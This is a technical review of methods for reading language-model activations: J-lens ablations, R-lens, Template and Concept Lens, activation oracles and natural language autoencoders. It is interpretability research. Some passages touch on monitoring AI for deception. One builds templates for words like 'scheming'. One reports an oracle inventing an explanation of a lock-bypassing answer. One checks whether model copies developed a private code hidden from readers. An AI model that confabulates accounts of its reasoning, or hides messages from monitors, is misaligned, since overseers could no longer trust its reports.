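Gurnee and colleagues traced how J-space components influence one another while Sonnet 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. The trace contains the results 21, 42 and 49, as well as "doubled", and replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changes the answer to 70. But 21 appears in the trace already computed, and swapping the 4 or the 17 has essentially no effect.

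The last addition is partly visible. Swapping the 7 makes the matching answer more likely, but not the most likely. The researchers suggest that the model has combined "plus" and "7" into one operation, as it did with "times" and "2", but that no token means "add seven". In these traces, most of the influence on the answer comes from outside the J-space. Part of that influence could come from content the lens should have identified, because the algorithm that picks the token vectors sometimes picks one that is close but wrong.

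### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested which abilities depend on the J-space by removing the ten most active token vectors at every position, over a narrower or wider band of layers. They did not remove vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself. Ordinary text prediction changed relatively little. When it did change, the model tended to lose something it had inferred from the context, such as a botanist's nationality, and to continue with something more generic.

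They then tested fourteen tasks. Even the widest removal had almost no effect on five of them:

- multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU)
- finding the odd one out
- copying an answer from a passage (SQuAD)
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA)

On seven other tasks, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5, whose J-space was intact. These tasks were decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, answering multi-step questions, translating and writing sonnets. The remaining two tasks were versions of the same school mathematics problems. Sonnet coped much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced what it would otherwise have held in the J-space.

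Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can parse, classify and extract text without the J-space, but needs it to assemble an abstract idea and generate something from it. The results also fit a simpler description, that the model does worse when it has to find its own words. It has to do so in the seven tasks that suffered, but can answer the five unaffected ones with a label, a letter or words from the prompt. Exam questions and trivia questions both test knowledge, yet only the trivia scores collapsed. Sparing the most likely next tokens doesn't fully control for this, because token vectors also affect words further ahead. Asking the same trivia questions with and without answer choices would show how much of the damage is to reasoning and how much is to finding words.

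Another experiment compared tasks that all depend on the language of a passage. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model labeled the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that interrupted the text. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all of these tasks. So the model must also represent the language in some other form, which it uses to continue the passage and detect the interruption.

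This fits the view that what the lens misses is routine, as long as there is an independent way to tell which tasks are routine. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot predict which computations will use the J-space. They also suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that does not need the J-space. By that definition, everything the model does without the J-space would count as automatic, however complicated.

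Dehaene and Naccache describe a preliminary experiment that avoids some of this difficulty by varying only the distance between two words. The model receives sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that "violin", for example, always leads to "river". Removing the J-space impaired the model's completions when many unrelated words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

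### Whether token vectors are the right directions

The model's weights also amplify J-space directions more than the other directions tested. Gurnee and colleagues fed single vectors of equal length into the next layer's feed-forward block and measured the size of the output. In the workspace layers, the block amplified token vectors up to about ten times as much as it typically amplified random directions, but it amplified the output directions of individual neurons no more than random ones.

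The researchers then sorted SAE features into six groups by lens-kurtosis. The block amplified the top 1% the most and amplified the bottom half hardly more than random directions. In the early workspace layers, it amplified the top features more than the token vectors, either because these features aren't restricted to single tokens, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest, or because the token vectors are noisy.

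Token vectors are approximations whether they miss concepts or are just noisy, but noise alone would not mean that any concepts are missing. Comparing features that clearly stand for one word, such as "limit", with that word's own token vector would help to separate the two explanations. If the features still had the advantage, noise could account for it.

Butlin and colleagues question whether the amplification shows that these directions belong to a single working memory. The J-lens picks out directions with a strong effect on later output, so we should expect them to have strong effects inside the model too, even if they did not belong to one.

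The commentators also disagree about the estimate that about 25 token vectors are active at a time. Dehaene and Naccache think it may overstate the number of ideas, because several tokens can describe one object or scene. Butlin and colleagues think it may understate the model's working memory capacity, because it leaves out concepts without tokens. The estimate could have both errors, so it is weak evidence of how much the model can hold in working memory.

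### Early layers and the R-lens

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. This may reflect the model itself, because in the experiment with mixed country names, a measurement that does not use the vocabulary changed abruptly at the same depth. But the lens may also be at fault. Gurnee and colleagues found that the token vectors in early layers occupy only a small part of the activation space, which leaves the lens little room to tell concepts apart. When the country name was unambiguous, it began to appear in the readouts after only a few layers. Yona and colleagues also found neurons for particular people in Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all in its first six layers. Early layers can therefore contain specific concepts that the model uses.

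Researchers fit a J-lens by passing gradients backwards from the end of the model. *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) addresses the errors that are likely to build up on the way, which should affect the early layers most. The R-lens leaves the model's own calculations unchanged but changes the rules for the gradients, using a technique called relevance propagation. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses, lists three such changes.

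The first applies where the model divides an activation by its own size. Making the activation longer doesn't change the result, so the ordinary gradient in that direction is zero, even though the result depends on the activation. The R-lens treats the divisor as a constant.

The second applies to a function in the feed-forward block,

f(x) = x · σ(x)

where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1. At x = −2, the output is 0.12 times the input, but the slope of the function is −0.09. An ordinary gradient therefore has the wrong sign as a measure of how the input contributed. The R-lens treats σ(x) as a constant, which gives 0.12.

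The third applies where the block multiplies two values, u and v. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives uv, so the two attributions add up to 2uv, twice the product. The R-lens therefore halves the gradients.

With these changes, the R-lens estimates how much each part of an activation contributes to the output, instead of the effect of a tiny change to the activation. Its early-layer readouts are cleaner, so at least some of the J-lens's noise there comes from the method. But cleaner readouts are not necessarily more faithful, and the R-lens lacks the J-lens's direct link to the effect of a real change. Swaps in the early layers would be a natural test of faithfulness. Viswanath suggests also testing whether attention carries R-lens vectors between positions more strongly than J-lens vectors. If it does, the R-lens vectors are probably closer to the directions the model uses. Whatever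 these tests show, the R-lens still produces a list of single tokens.

### Models that do more than write

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for why the J-space is verbal. One is that language models can only write, which leads to the prediction that image-generating models could develop a visual component in their workspace. The other is that text is both the input and the output, which implies that reading images should make the workspace somewhat less verbal, even in a model that writes only text. Comparing similar models that handle only text, read images, or both read and generate images could therefore separate the two explanations.

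Some models generate images as sequences of tokens, each standing for a small piece of the picture. Researchers could compute J-lens vectors for these tokens in the same way as for words. But a shape usually covers many pieces, so, like "blackmail", it would have no single vector. Active image tokens might also mean only that the model is preparing to draw. A better test would be to have the model mentally rotate an unfamiliar shape and answer a question about it with one letter. If swapping the visual component changed the letter while no word for the shape was active, the model would be reasoning with content that has no name.

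Dehaene and Naccache propose an experiment that needs only a model that can read images. Researchers would show the model the same image at increasing contrast and measure whether its J-space representation switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. The experiment would show how visual information enters the J-space, but it could not reveal a visual part of the workspace because the measurement would still depend on tokens.

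Nanda raises a similar issue about future models that reason by passing vectors to themselves instead of writing out their steps. With enough training of this kind, their representations may drift away from the directions that correspond to words. The individual steps would have neither text input nor text output, so the workspace would be less verbal under both of Gurnee and colleagues' explanations.

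## Building a direction for a whole word or phrase

The unembedding matrix has no row for "blackmail" or "black hole", so a direction for such a concept has to come from the model's activations. Template Lens averages activations from texts in which the model is about to write the word or phrase. Concept Lens gives the model the concept's name and looks for the effect of that name on the activations that follow. Researchers can use the vector from either method like a token vector, to score an activation or to swap one concept for another.

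### Template Lens

An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes Template Lens. Gurnee and colleagues listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each. Each passage stops just before the word would naturally come next and never contains the word itself. For "photosynthesis", a passage could describe leaves in sunlight and break off after "through a process called". The passages for a word vary in topic and style, so they mainly share the word that should follow. The researchers ran the model on the passages and averaged the activations at the last position to get a mean vector μ_w(ℓ) for each word w at each layer ℓ.

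Part of this vector is the same for every word, since all the passages are unfinished English text. The researchers therefore subtracted the overall mean μ(ℓ). They then multiplied the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ_ℓ, a step called whitening:

t_w(ℓ) = (Σ_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w(ℓ) − μ(ℓ))

The small constant λ, which multiplies the identity matrix I, keeps directions in which the activations hardly vary from dominating the result.

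Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the second, and activations in contexts leading up to "blackmail" differ from the average by (2, 1). The shift of 1 in the second dimension is much better evidence that the word is coming, because it is a full standard deviation, compared with a fifth of one in the first. Dividing each difference by the variance of its dimension gives (0.02, 1), so the template for "blackmail" points almost entirely along the second dimension.

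A template should also resemble the vector that the J-lens would have for the word if the word had a token. The argument uses Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables. Let x be an activation with mean μ and covariance Σ, and let g(x) be the probability that the model writes w next. If x is Gaussian, then

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

The left side is the average effect of a small nudge on the chance of writing w, which is roughly what the J-lens measures. On the right, multiplying by g(x) gives more weight to contexts in which w is likely. If w comes next with overall probability p_w, the weighted average works out as

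E[g(x)(x − μ)] = p_w (μ_w − μ)

So the right side points in the same direction as the template, apart from the effect of λ. This lets Template Lens estimate an average gradient without computing any gradients, which avoids the problem that a model can compute the probability of "hole" only after "black" is in the text.

Real activations are not Gaussian, and the next word depends on activations at earlier positions as well as on x. The two lenses also measure different things, since the passages always stop immediately before the word, while the J-lens also averages over effects later in the text.

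*Template lens* (ec75hash, 2026), a small public replication on Qwen3.6-27B, compared the two kinds of vector. For words with their own token, the median cosine between the template and the J-lens vector was 0.115. Random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so the vectors are clearly related but far from identical. The replication's size may explain part of the difference, because 12 words and 624 passages are too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 5,120 dimensions.

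### How well templates work

In the email scenario, Template Lens lists "blackmail" at the same position where the J-lens lists "black" and "ext". On the question that depends on photosynthesis, Template Lens ranks "photosynthesis" first. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changes the model's answer about the composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German", and the reverse swap works on a question about Beethoven. Templates have no clear advantage for concepts that already have a token. On one set of questions, they were slightly worse than the J-lens for reading concepts and somewhat better for swapping them. On another set, they were better for reading and worse for swapping.

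Gurnee and colleagues found several faults in the template method. Templates sometimes show the final answer in early layers and skip the intermediate concept, as the tuned lens does, probably because both methods fit a linear predictor of what the model will write. Templates are also surprisingly poor at predicting the next word in the final layer, where the model has nearly finished choosing it. When the next word was in the method's vocabulary, it reached the top ten only 67% of the time. A small set of words also ranked near the top on many transcripts with no apparent connection to them. Removing these words from the vocabulary helped, but the researchers don't consider this a principled solution.

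A template's accuracy depends on the passages used to build it. In *Template lens*, ec75hash also built templates for 175 words, mostly to do with deception and honesty, from passages written by GPT-5.4. For 13 of the words, including "scheming" and "infiltrate", Qwen rarely ranked the intended word among its 50 most likely continuations. A passage that leads one model to predict "scheming" may not lead another to predict it. Keeping only the passages for which the intended word was among Qwen's likely continuations made the templates less accurate, because too few passages remained. The templates also confused words with similar meanings and made errors on words with several meanings. The template for "bluff", for example, responded to "cliff".

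The replication only partly reproduced the Tchaikovsky swap. It used a cruder intervention that added the difference between the two words' mean activations. Replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the answer from Russia to Germany at some settings. The reverse swap made the model bring up Tchaikovsky's music but didn't change the answer. A control that replaced "fire" with "mirror" disrupted unrelated text.

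The most serious restriction is that someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each entry takes a few hundred runs of the model. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a larger set of templates for Qwen3.6-27B, which covers 13,174 words and names, and a version that adds several hundred phrases. One of these phrases is "what this means", which is close to the idea that Nanda's group could see in Qwen only because Qwen's vocabulary happens to contain a Chinese token for it. But no list can include every useful phrase, and the phrase that matters in a given text may be missing from it.

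### Concept Lens, step by step

Gong and colleagues designed Concept Lens to work without a fixed list of phrases. It generates a few candidate phrases for each text, then builds a direction for each one. Their main example is a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, which the model should complete with "event horizon". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth and has no entry for "black hole".

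To find candidates, Concept Lens takes first tokens from the top 100 entries of the J-lens ranking, up to 20 each from places 1–20, 21–50 and 51–100. It then prompts the model with the original sentence, a statement that a model reading that sentence will think of a concept, and one of these tokens. Given "black", for example, the model can continue with "hole". Concept Lens searches for the most probable phrases of up to four tokens, including the first, and devotes most of the search to the highest-ranked first tokens. After removing duplicates, it keeps at most 25 phrases.

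The next step makes a vector for each phrase. The model reads a fixed text, called a carrier, that asks it to remember the concept "black hole" and then mentions that the capital of France is Paris. The sentence about Paris is the same for every phrase, so any difference in its activations must come from the phrase before it. Gong and colleagues subtract the average activation μ_t at each position t in that sentence and take a weighted mean of what remains:

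v_C = Σ_t α_t (h_t(C) − μ_t)

Here h_t(C) is the activation at position t when the carrier contains concept C. The averages and the weights α_t come from 300 words that have their own tokens. For these words, the researchers could check how closely the trace at each position aligned with the word's J-lens vector, and they gave more weight to positions where it aligned better. The method depends on the model keeping a concept active while it processes unrelated text. This is plausible because Gurnee and colleagues found that a concept mentioned in an instruction often shows up in the readout while the model copies an unrelated sentence.

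For Llama-3.1-8B the carrier vector comes from layer 27, but the activation in the example comes from layer 24. The two layers may represent the same concept along different directions. Concept Lens therefore looks for a layer-24 vector with nearly the same downstream effect:

v′ = the v that minimises ‖J_24 v − J_27 v_C‖² + λ‖v‖²

The λ term prevents very long solutions. Without it, the method would need an enormous vector to reproduce any effect to which layer 24 barely contributes. If σ is the factor by which J_24 stretches a direction, the procedure keeps a fraction σ² / (σ² + λ) of the effect along that direction. Gong and colleagues set λ to a hundredth of the average σ². A direction with an average σ² therefore keeps 99% of its effect, and one with a hundredth of the average σ² keeps half.

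The last step compares "black hole" with the activation h. Let q = norm(J_24 h), the vector that the J-lens would multiply by the unembedding matrix, and let unit(z) be z scaled to length 1. Apart from a constant that they share, the scores for a concept C and a token w are

score(C) = ⟨unit(norm(J_24 v′)), q⟩

score(w) = ⟨unit(u_w), q⟩

where u_w is the token's row in W_U. Phrases and tokens can now compete in one ranking, and in this example "black hole" comes first. Scaling every vector to length 1 also removes the advantage that tokens with longer rows have in an ordinary lens.

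Both scores depend on the averaged Jacobian. Concept Lens can name a concept that has no single token, but like the J-lens, it misses content whose effects cancel in the average. It also requires a short phrase for each concept, so a character count would be hard to find with it even if the count affected q.

### Whether the directions match their concepts

A direction built for "black hole" is hard to check because the phrase has no J-lens vector of its own to compare it with. Gong and colleagues therefore used the test in which they split single-token words such as "airport" into "air" and "port". They put each split word in the carrier, built its vector, and looked for the closest of the 500 words' own J-lens vectors. The closest was the right word's vector 98.0% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model. Vectors made from the fragments had matched at most 66.8% of the time.

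A constructed direction can pick the right word out of 500 without being an accurate vector. In a related check on three of the models, using the R-lens, the constructed direction put the right token in the top ten of the entire vocabulary for over 99% of the words, but its median cosine with that token's row was only 0.34 to 0.45. This is enough to identify the token, because nearly all other tokens have cosines close to zero. It is a rough match for an intervention, however, because at most about a fifth of the vector's squared length lies along the intended direction.

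The words in this test also have tokens of their own, so the model has had ample opportunity to learn a unified representation of "airport". It might merge the words of a rarer phrase less completely. The constructed vectors were much less reliable at distinguishing pairs such as "black hole" and "black coffee", which are closer to the real problem.

### Finding the right candidate

The main test used the 2,400 clozes, Gong and colleagues' term for sentences with an unnamed intermediate concept. A method succeeded if it ranked the concept in the top ten at any workspace layer. Averaged over the five models, Concept Lens succeeded on 36.6% of the clozes with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, while Template Lens succeeded on 21.7%. This criterion is generous because a success could come at any of 26 to 52 layers, but a random ordering would still have succeeded less than 0.1% of the time.

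With the J-lens, the results for the separate stages were as follows, in percent of clozes:

| Model | Concept among the candidates | Concept in the top ten | In the top ten when researchers supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2 | 44.3 | 91.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4 | 37.4 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6 | 31.5 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.1 | 23.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4 | 46.5 | 83.3 |

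Most failures happen in the search, before any scoring. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search proposed the correct concept, such as "black hole", for about half the clozes, and nine tenths of those concepts then reached the top ten. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates, the success rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%. The R-lens helps mainly because it gives the search better first tokens. With the concept supplied, it did better than the J-lens on two models and worse on the other three.

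A concept can be missing from the candidates because its first token is not in the top 100, because that token was not selected, or because the search dropped the right continuation. The wording of the text also matters. On the clozes that Gong and colleagues rephrased as direct questions, the success rate with the J-lens was 56% on Gemma-3-12B, 31% on Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.3% on Qwen3-14B. Failing to find a concept with Concept Lens on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

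Template Lens's low score also comes mostly from missing candidates. Gong and colleagues built their own version for this comparison, with 38,400 entries, three times as many as the original, but it contained only 25.7% of the target concepts. When a target was on the list, the lens ranked it in the top ten 77% to 91% of the time. The entries came from the dictionary-like database Open English WordNet, while more than a quarter of the clozes depend on people, characters or organisations. A list with more names would probably have done better.

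When the researchers supplied every target to both methods, Template Lens reached 67.5% to 80.8%, clearly below Concept Lens. The comparison favored Concept Lens, though, because it ranked each target against at most 25 other phrases, while Template Lens ranked each against tens of thousands of other stored concepts, many of them presumably related. Running both methods on the same list of phrases would be a fairer test.

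### How much comes from the activation

Concept Lens has access to the prompt when it searches for candidates, and a capable model can often guess the missing concept from the prompt alone. Gong and colleagues measured this by having the models propose concepts without any first token from a lens. The target was among the candidates for 43% to 71% of the clozes, depending on the model, compared with 43% to 76% when the R-lens supplied the first tokens. The first tokens raised the share by 5 to 21 percentage points on four models but lowered it from 62% to 43% on Qwen3.6-27B. A sensible phrase in the candidate list is therefore no evidence that the activation contains it.

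The evidence has to come from the scoring step, which uses the activation but ignores how probable the phrase was in the search. To check that the score depends on the activation, the researchers took pairs of clozes about the same property of different concepts. They pooled the candidates for both clozes, kept every candidate's vector fixed, and scored the pool once with the matching activation and once with the activation from the other cloze. The target was in the pool's top ten for 61% to 88% of the clozes with the matching activation, but for only 1% to 11% with the other. If the lens had only been returning plausible guesses, swapping the activation should have made little difference.

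This control rules out a lens that ignores the activation, but not one that responds only to the general topic. Given an activation from a sentence about gravity and light, such a lens should score "black hole" above an unrelated concept even if the model never inferred that the sentence describes a black hole. Pairs such as "black hole" and "neutron star" would be a harder test because they share a topic. At the single layer used for this control, the right concept also ranked first in the pool for only 5% to 13% of the clozes, so a reader would usually have to find it among several other phrases.

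Another comparison suggests that the targets in this benchmark can often be guessed from the prompt alone. The researchers took the phrases that each model had proposed without a lens and ranked them by the probability the model assigned to them as text, without using intermediate activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, Concept Lens with the R-lens placed the target in the top ten for 98% of the clozes, compared with 71% for the text probabilities. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 90% and 88%. The test favoured the text probabilities by including only clozes for which the model had guessed the target from the prompt, but it also favoured the lens by counting its best layer. For the larger model, at least, the readout adds little to what a reader could have guessed from the sentence.

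The benchmark also has no certain right answers. A model could go straight from "boundary", "gravity" and "light" to "event horizon" without representing a black hole at any point. The benchmark would then fail a readout that correctly omitted "black hole" and pass one that included it because of the topic. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not represent the concepts their clozes imply. Only the split-word test has a known correct vector, and it involves no reasoning.

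### Swaps with whole-phrase directions

Swaps give some evidence that the models use the concepts. For each pair of clozes, Gong and colleagues replaced the concept C in one with the concept D from the other. They scaled both vectors to length 1 and changed the activation to

h′ = h − ⟨h, v_C⟩ v_C + β v_D

They removed C at the last 12 positions and added D only at the last few, one position for each token in D's name. They set the strength β from the activation in D's own cloze rather than tuning it to make the swap succeed. A swap counted as clean only if the answer for D entered the model's top ten and the original answer dropped out.

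With the J-lens, the share of clean swaps ranged from 16% on Qwen3.6-27B to 59% on Llama-3.3-70B. The R-lens gave similar results. Adding D without removing C worked in 7% to 55% of trials, while adding a random vector of the same strength worked in at most 1.6%, so the particular direction matters. Removing C alone almost never produced the answer for D, as expected, but it pushed the original answer out of the top ten in more than half the trials.

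These rates are not comparable with the 70% that Gurnee and colleagues reported for single-token concepts, because their test required the new answer to come first. The experiment also doesn't show how the direction changes the answer. Each pair of clozes tests only one property, so the vector for "black hole" could partly encode "event horizon" and promote that answer directly. Swapping the same vector into questions about several properties, as Gurnee and colleagues did with countries, would make this explanation less likely.

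Template Lens produced clean swaps in only 1% to 10% of trials here, although Gurnee and colleagues had found its swaps about as effective for long names as for short ones. The studies used different models, templates and ways of editing the activation, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Whitening may also contribute. In the two-dimensional example above, contexts leading up to "blackmail" differ from others by (2, 1), but the template is (0.02, 1). The template detects the word well, but adding it to an activation doesn't reproduce the (2, 1) difference. Exchanging coordinates, as Gurnee and colleagues did, may be less sensitive to this mismatch than plain addition.

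### Readouts that differ when the answer does not

Gong and colleagues also applied Concept Lens to pairs of prompts with the same answer. In one pair of puzzles about who is the youngest, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor" both times, although one version contained contradictory statements. The readout at layer 17 favoured "contradiction between the statements" for that version and "youngest person" for the consistent one. In another pair, Qwen3-14B answered 6 to two counting problems, but one readout contained "combinations formula" and the other "permutations without repetition".

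A phrase like "contradiction between the statements" expresses a relation that a reader would have to infer from a list containing "contradiction" and "statement". If the result holds up, it would mean that Llama detected the contradiction but answered as though there were none. But the activation and the candidates both come from a text that does contain a contradiction, so the phrase might describe a feature of the text that has no influence on the answer. Removing the phrase's direction while asking the model whether the statements are consistent would help settle this.

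The third example has a better comparison because the researchers give the rank of one phrase in both contexts. "Humour or irony" ranked 3rd when a speaker used an expression sarcastically and 4,930th when the speaker used the same expression sincerely. All three are single examples, so they don't measure how often the method succeeds.

### What the two methods cost

Gong and colleagues compared the resources needed to prepare Concept Lens and the templates on Qwen3.6-27B, assuming that a J-lens already exists. Calibrating Concept Lens for 52 layers took at most 0.1 hours on an A100. Building the 38,400 templates took 20 to 30 hours on the same hardware, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for a commercial model to write the passages. The templates take up 43 GiB of storage, compared with 5 GiB for Concept Lens.

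Concept Lens takes about 4.4 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.56 seconds for Template Lens, because it has to generate phrases and run a carrier for each one. Template Lens needs processor time up front to build the templates, but its faster runs make up for that after roughly 19,000 to 28,000 prompts, not counting the passages. Concept Lens is therefore more efficient for examining a few positions in a new model, especially when nobody knows which phrases to expect. Templates are better for searching many transcripts for a known list of concepts.

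### Larger vocabularies and newer lenses

Adding phrases to a lens enlarges the J-space, since there are more vectors from which to build each activation. Gurnee and colleagues propose a way to measure how much this changes. For a vocabulary F, let d_F(x) be the distance between an activation x and the closest sparse combination of F's vectors. The difference between two vocabularies F and G is then

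Δ(F, G) = √E[(d_F(x) − d_G(x))²]

averaged over activations that the model actually produces. If Δ shrinks towards zero as researchers add phrases to two different lists, both lists approximate the activations equally well. They need not be capturing the same content, because two vocabularies can each miss a different part of an activation and be left with the same error. Extra vectors also reduce the error even when they are random, so any gain from phrases needs a comparison with the same number of random vectors.

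Newer lenses don't necessarily remove the restriction to single tokens. *iLens*, from November 2026, still treats a concept as one token from the vocabulary. It replaces the J-lens's linear map with the model's own remaining layers. It runs one activation through those layers while blocking attention to every other position, so nothing else in the prompt can contribute to the result. By default, it also weakens the last fifth of the layers, which would otherwise push the readout towards the next token. On five tests with images, the readout's top ten for Qwen3-VL-8B contained the right word 55% of the time on average, compared with 25% for an older method.

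When *iLens* edits an activation, it lets later tokens attend to that activation and to one another but not to the earlier text. The same arrangement could in principle score a phrase. A researcher could place "black" after the activation and measure how much more likely "hole" becomes than when "black" follows an unrelated activation. The comparison is needed because "hole" follows "black" fairly often, whatever the model has been reading.

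## Describing an activation in free text

Template Lens and Concept Lens can compare an activation only with phrases that a person or a search has already produced. Other methods have a language model describe the activation instead. The description can range from a phrase to several paragraphs, and it can express relations that a list of tokens leaves out, such as who is threatening whom. But a language model will write fluent text about almost any vector, so the description may reflect the describing model's tendencies more than the activation.

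### Patchscopes and SelfIE

Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, have the model describe its own activations without any training. A researcher runs the model on a source text and saves the activation of interest, then runs the model on a second prompt that asks about a placeholder such as "x", putting the saved activation in the placeholder's position. The model continues as though the placeholder were whatever the activation represents. In an example from *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024), an activation for "UK" from layer 4 leads the model to write about a country. Kaplan and colleagues used the same approach with the prompt "Repeat this word twice" to recover whole words from their last fragment.

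Goswami and Bompilwar point out that when the output makes no sense, it is hard to tell whether the problem lies in the source model, the describing model or the prompt. Sensible output is also ambiguous, because the describing model may be filling in what usually goes with the word.

*Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) tests for this with colours, on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. A source text might mention a purple banana. The researchers take the activation at "banana", insert it into a question about whether the colour of x is yellow or purple, and count how often the model gives the colour from the text. They ask with the options in both orders, and compare cases where the model is biased towards the usual colour with cases where it is not. Gong and colleagues report that familiar word associations can override the information in the activation. This happened even when the model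 had only two options, and an open-ended description gives it many more chances to follow familiar associations instead of the activation.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, such as what language a text is in. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training oracles for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, on about a million examples each. The examples are classification tasks, predictions of the tokens before or after the activations, and questions about conversations in which a known instruction determines the answer. Training took 10 GPU-hours on an H100 for Qwen3-8B and 90 on an H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. The oracles could also examine fine-tuned versions of a model without being trained further.

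A researcher can ask an oracle about any property, but the question itself suggests an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores of oracles trained on Claude Opus 4.6 by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked why the model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, made up a story about memorable brand names.

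An oracle's correct answer can also be misleading if the oracle recovered the input text from the activation and worked out the answer itself. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues call this problem text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). For example, an oracle might say that an activation represents France after the model has read a sentence about croissants and the Louvre. If the oracle recovered the words "croissants" and "Louvre" and inferred France from them, its answer doesn't show that the model had inferred France, which is what a researcher looking for intermediate concepts needs to know.

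Bauer and colleagues tried to improve the oracles with better conversational data, text the model had written, activations from more layers and positions, and a stronger injection of the activation. The oracles became more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

Oracles can also fail to mention something that is in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts. An oracle's "no" is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

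### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's input vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, reads this description and produces a vector. Training adjusts both copies to bring that vector closer to the original:

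loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here V(h) is the verbalizer's description of the activation h, and R is the reconstructor. The researchers scale all activations to length 1. They report success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

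The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus reads a text that stops at a random point and lists what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" there. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This training gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the initial style, then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

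The descriptions therefore take their form from Opus's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The results can still be informative. When Opus 4.6 reaches the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activation already mentions a rabbit, which the model then uses as the rhyme. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs also handle word analogies, so the mapping from activations to text has some compositional structure. An NLA trained on one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of FVE.

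### What a good reconstruction shows

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that regenerating an activation from a describer's text does not rule out that the describer made things up, because text can identify an activation without describing it. A catalogue number, for example, is enough to find a book but contains nothing about the plot. A false sentence can likewise help the reconstructor as long as it reliably accompanies a certain kind of activation.

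Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. They shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions may still be false, since translation preserves false claims too.

Many of the claims in NLA descriptions are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific source that the passage did not mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat throughout training. Removing a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Broad claims about a text's theme were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred across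 neighbouring tokens. All these checks concern claims about the input text, which anyone can verify. The reason for using an NLA is to learn what the model is computing, and these checks do not measure how often its descriptions are wrong about that.

The blog post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* cites an experiment in which a language model wrote a description from the text alone, without seeing the activation. The activation could be reconstructed from this description about as well as from the real verbalizer's. If that holds generally, a verbalizer could achieve a high FVE just by recovering and summarising the text.

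A better test is to inject a concept by adding a vector for it to the activations while the model reads an unrelated text. A describer that only summarises the text would be unlikely to mention the concept. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports this test for 58 concepts on Qwen3-8B. The NLA could name injected concepts, and it got better at this for most of its training. Viswanath found similar evidence on Llama-3.3-70B, where an NLA nearly always identified a concept even from the part outside the J-space. NLAs therefore do read activations, including parts that a token list misses. But an injected vector can be much stronger than a concept that arises naturally, so an NLA that passes this test may still miss a faint intermediate step.

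The results also depend on which layer the activations come from. Bazzani and Mossing injected the concepts at layer 12, and the NLA named them more reliably from activations at layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, although it had been trained on layer 24. Giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once made it more sensitive to injected concepts.

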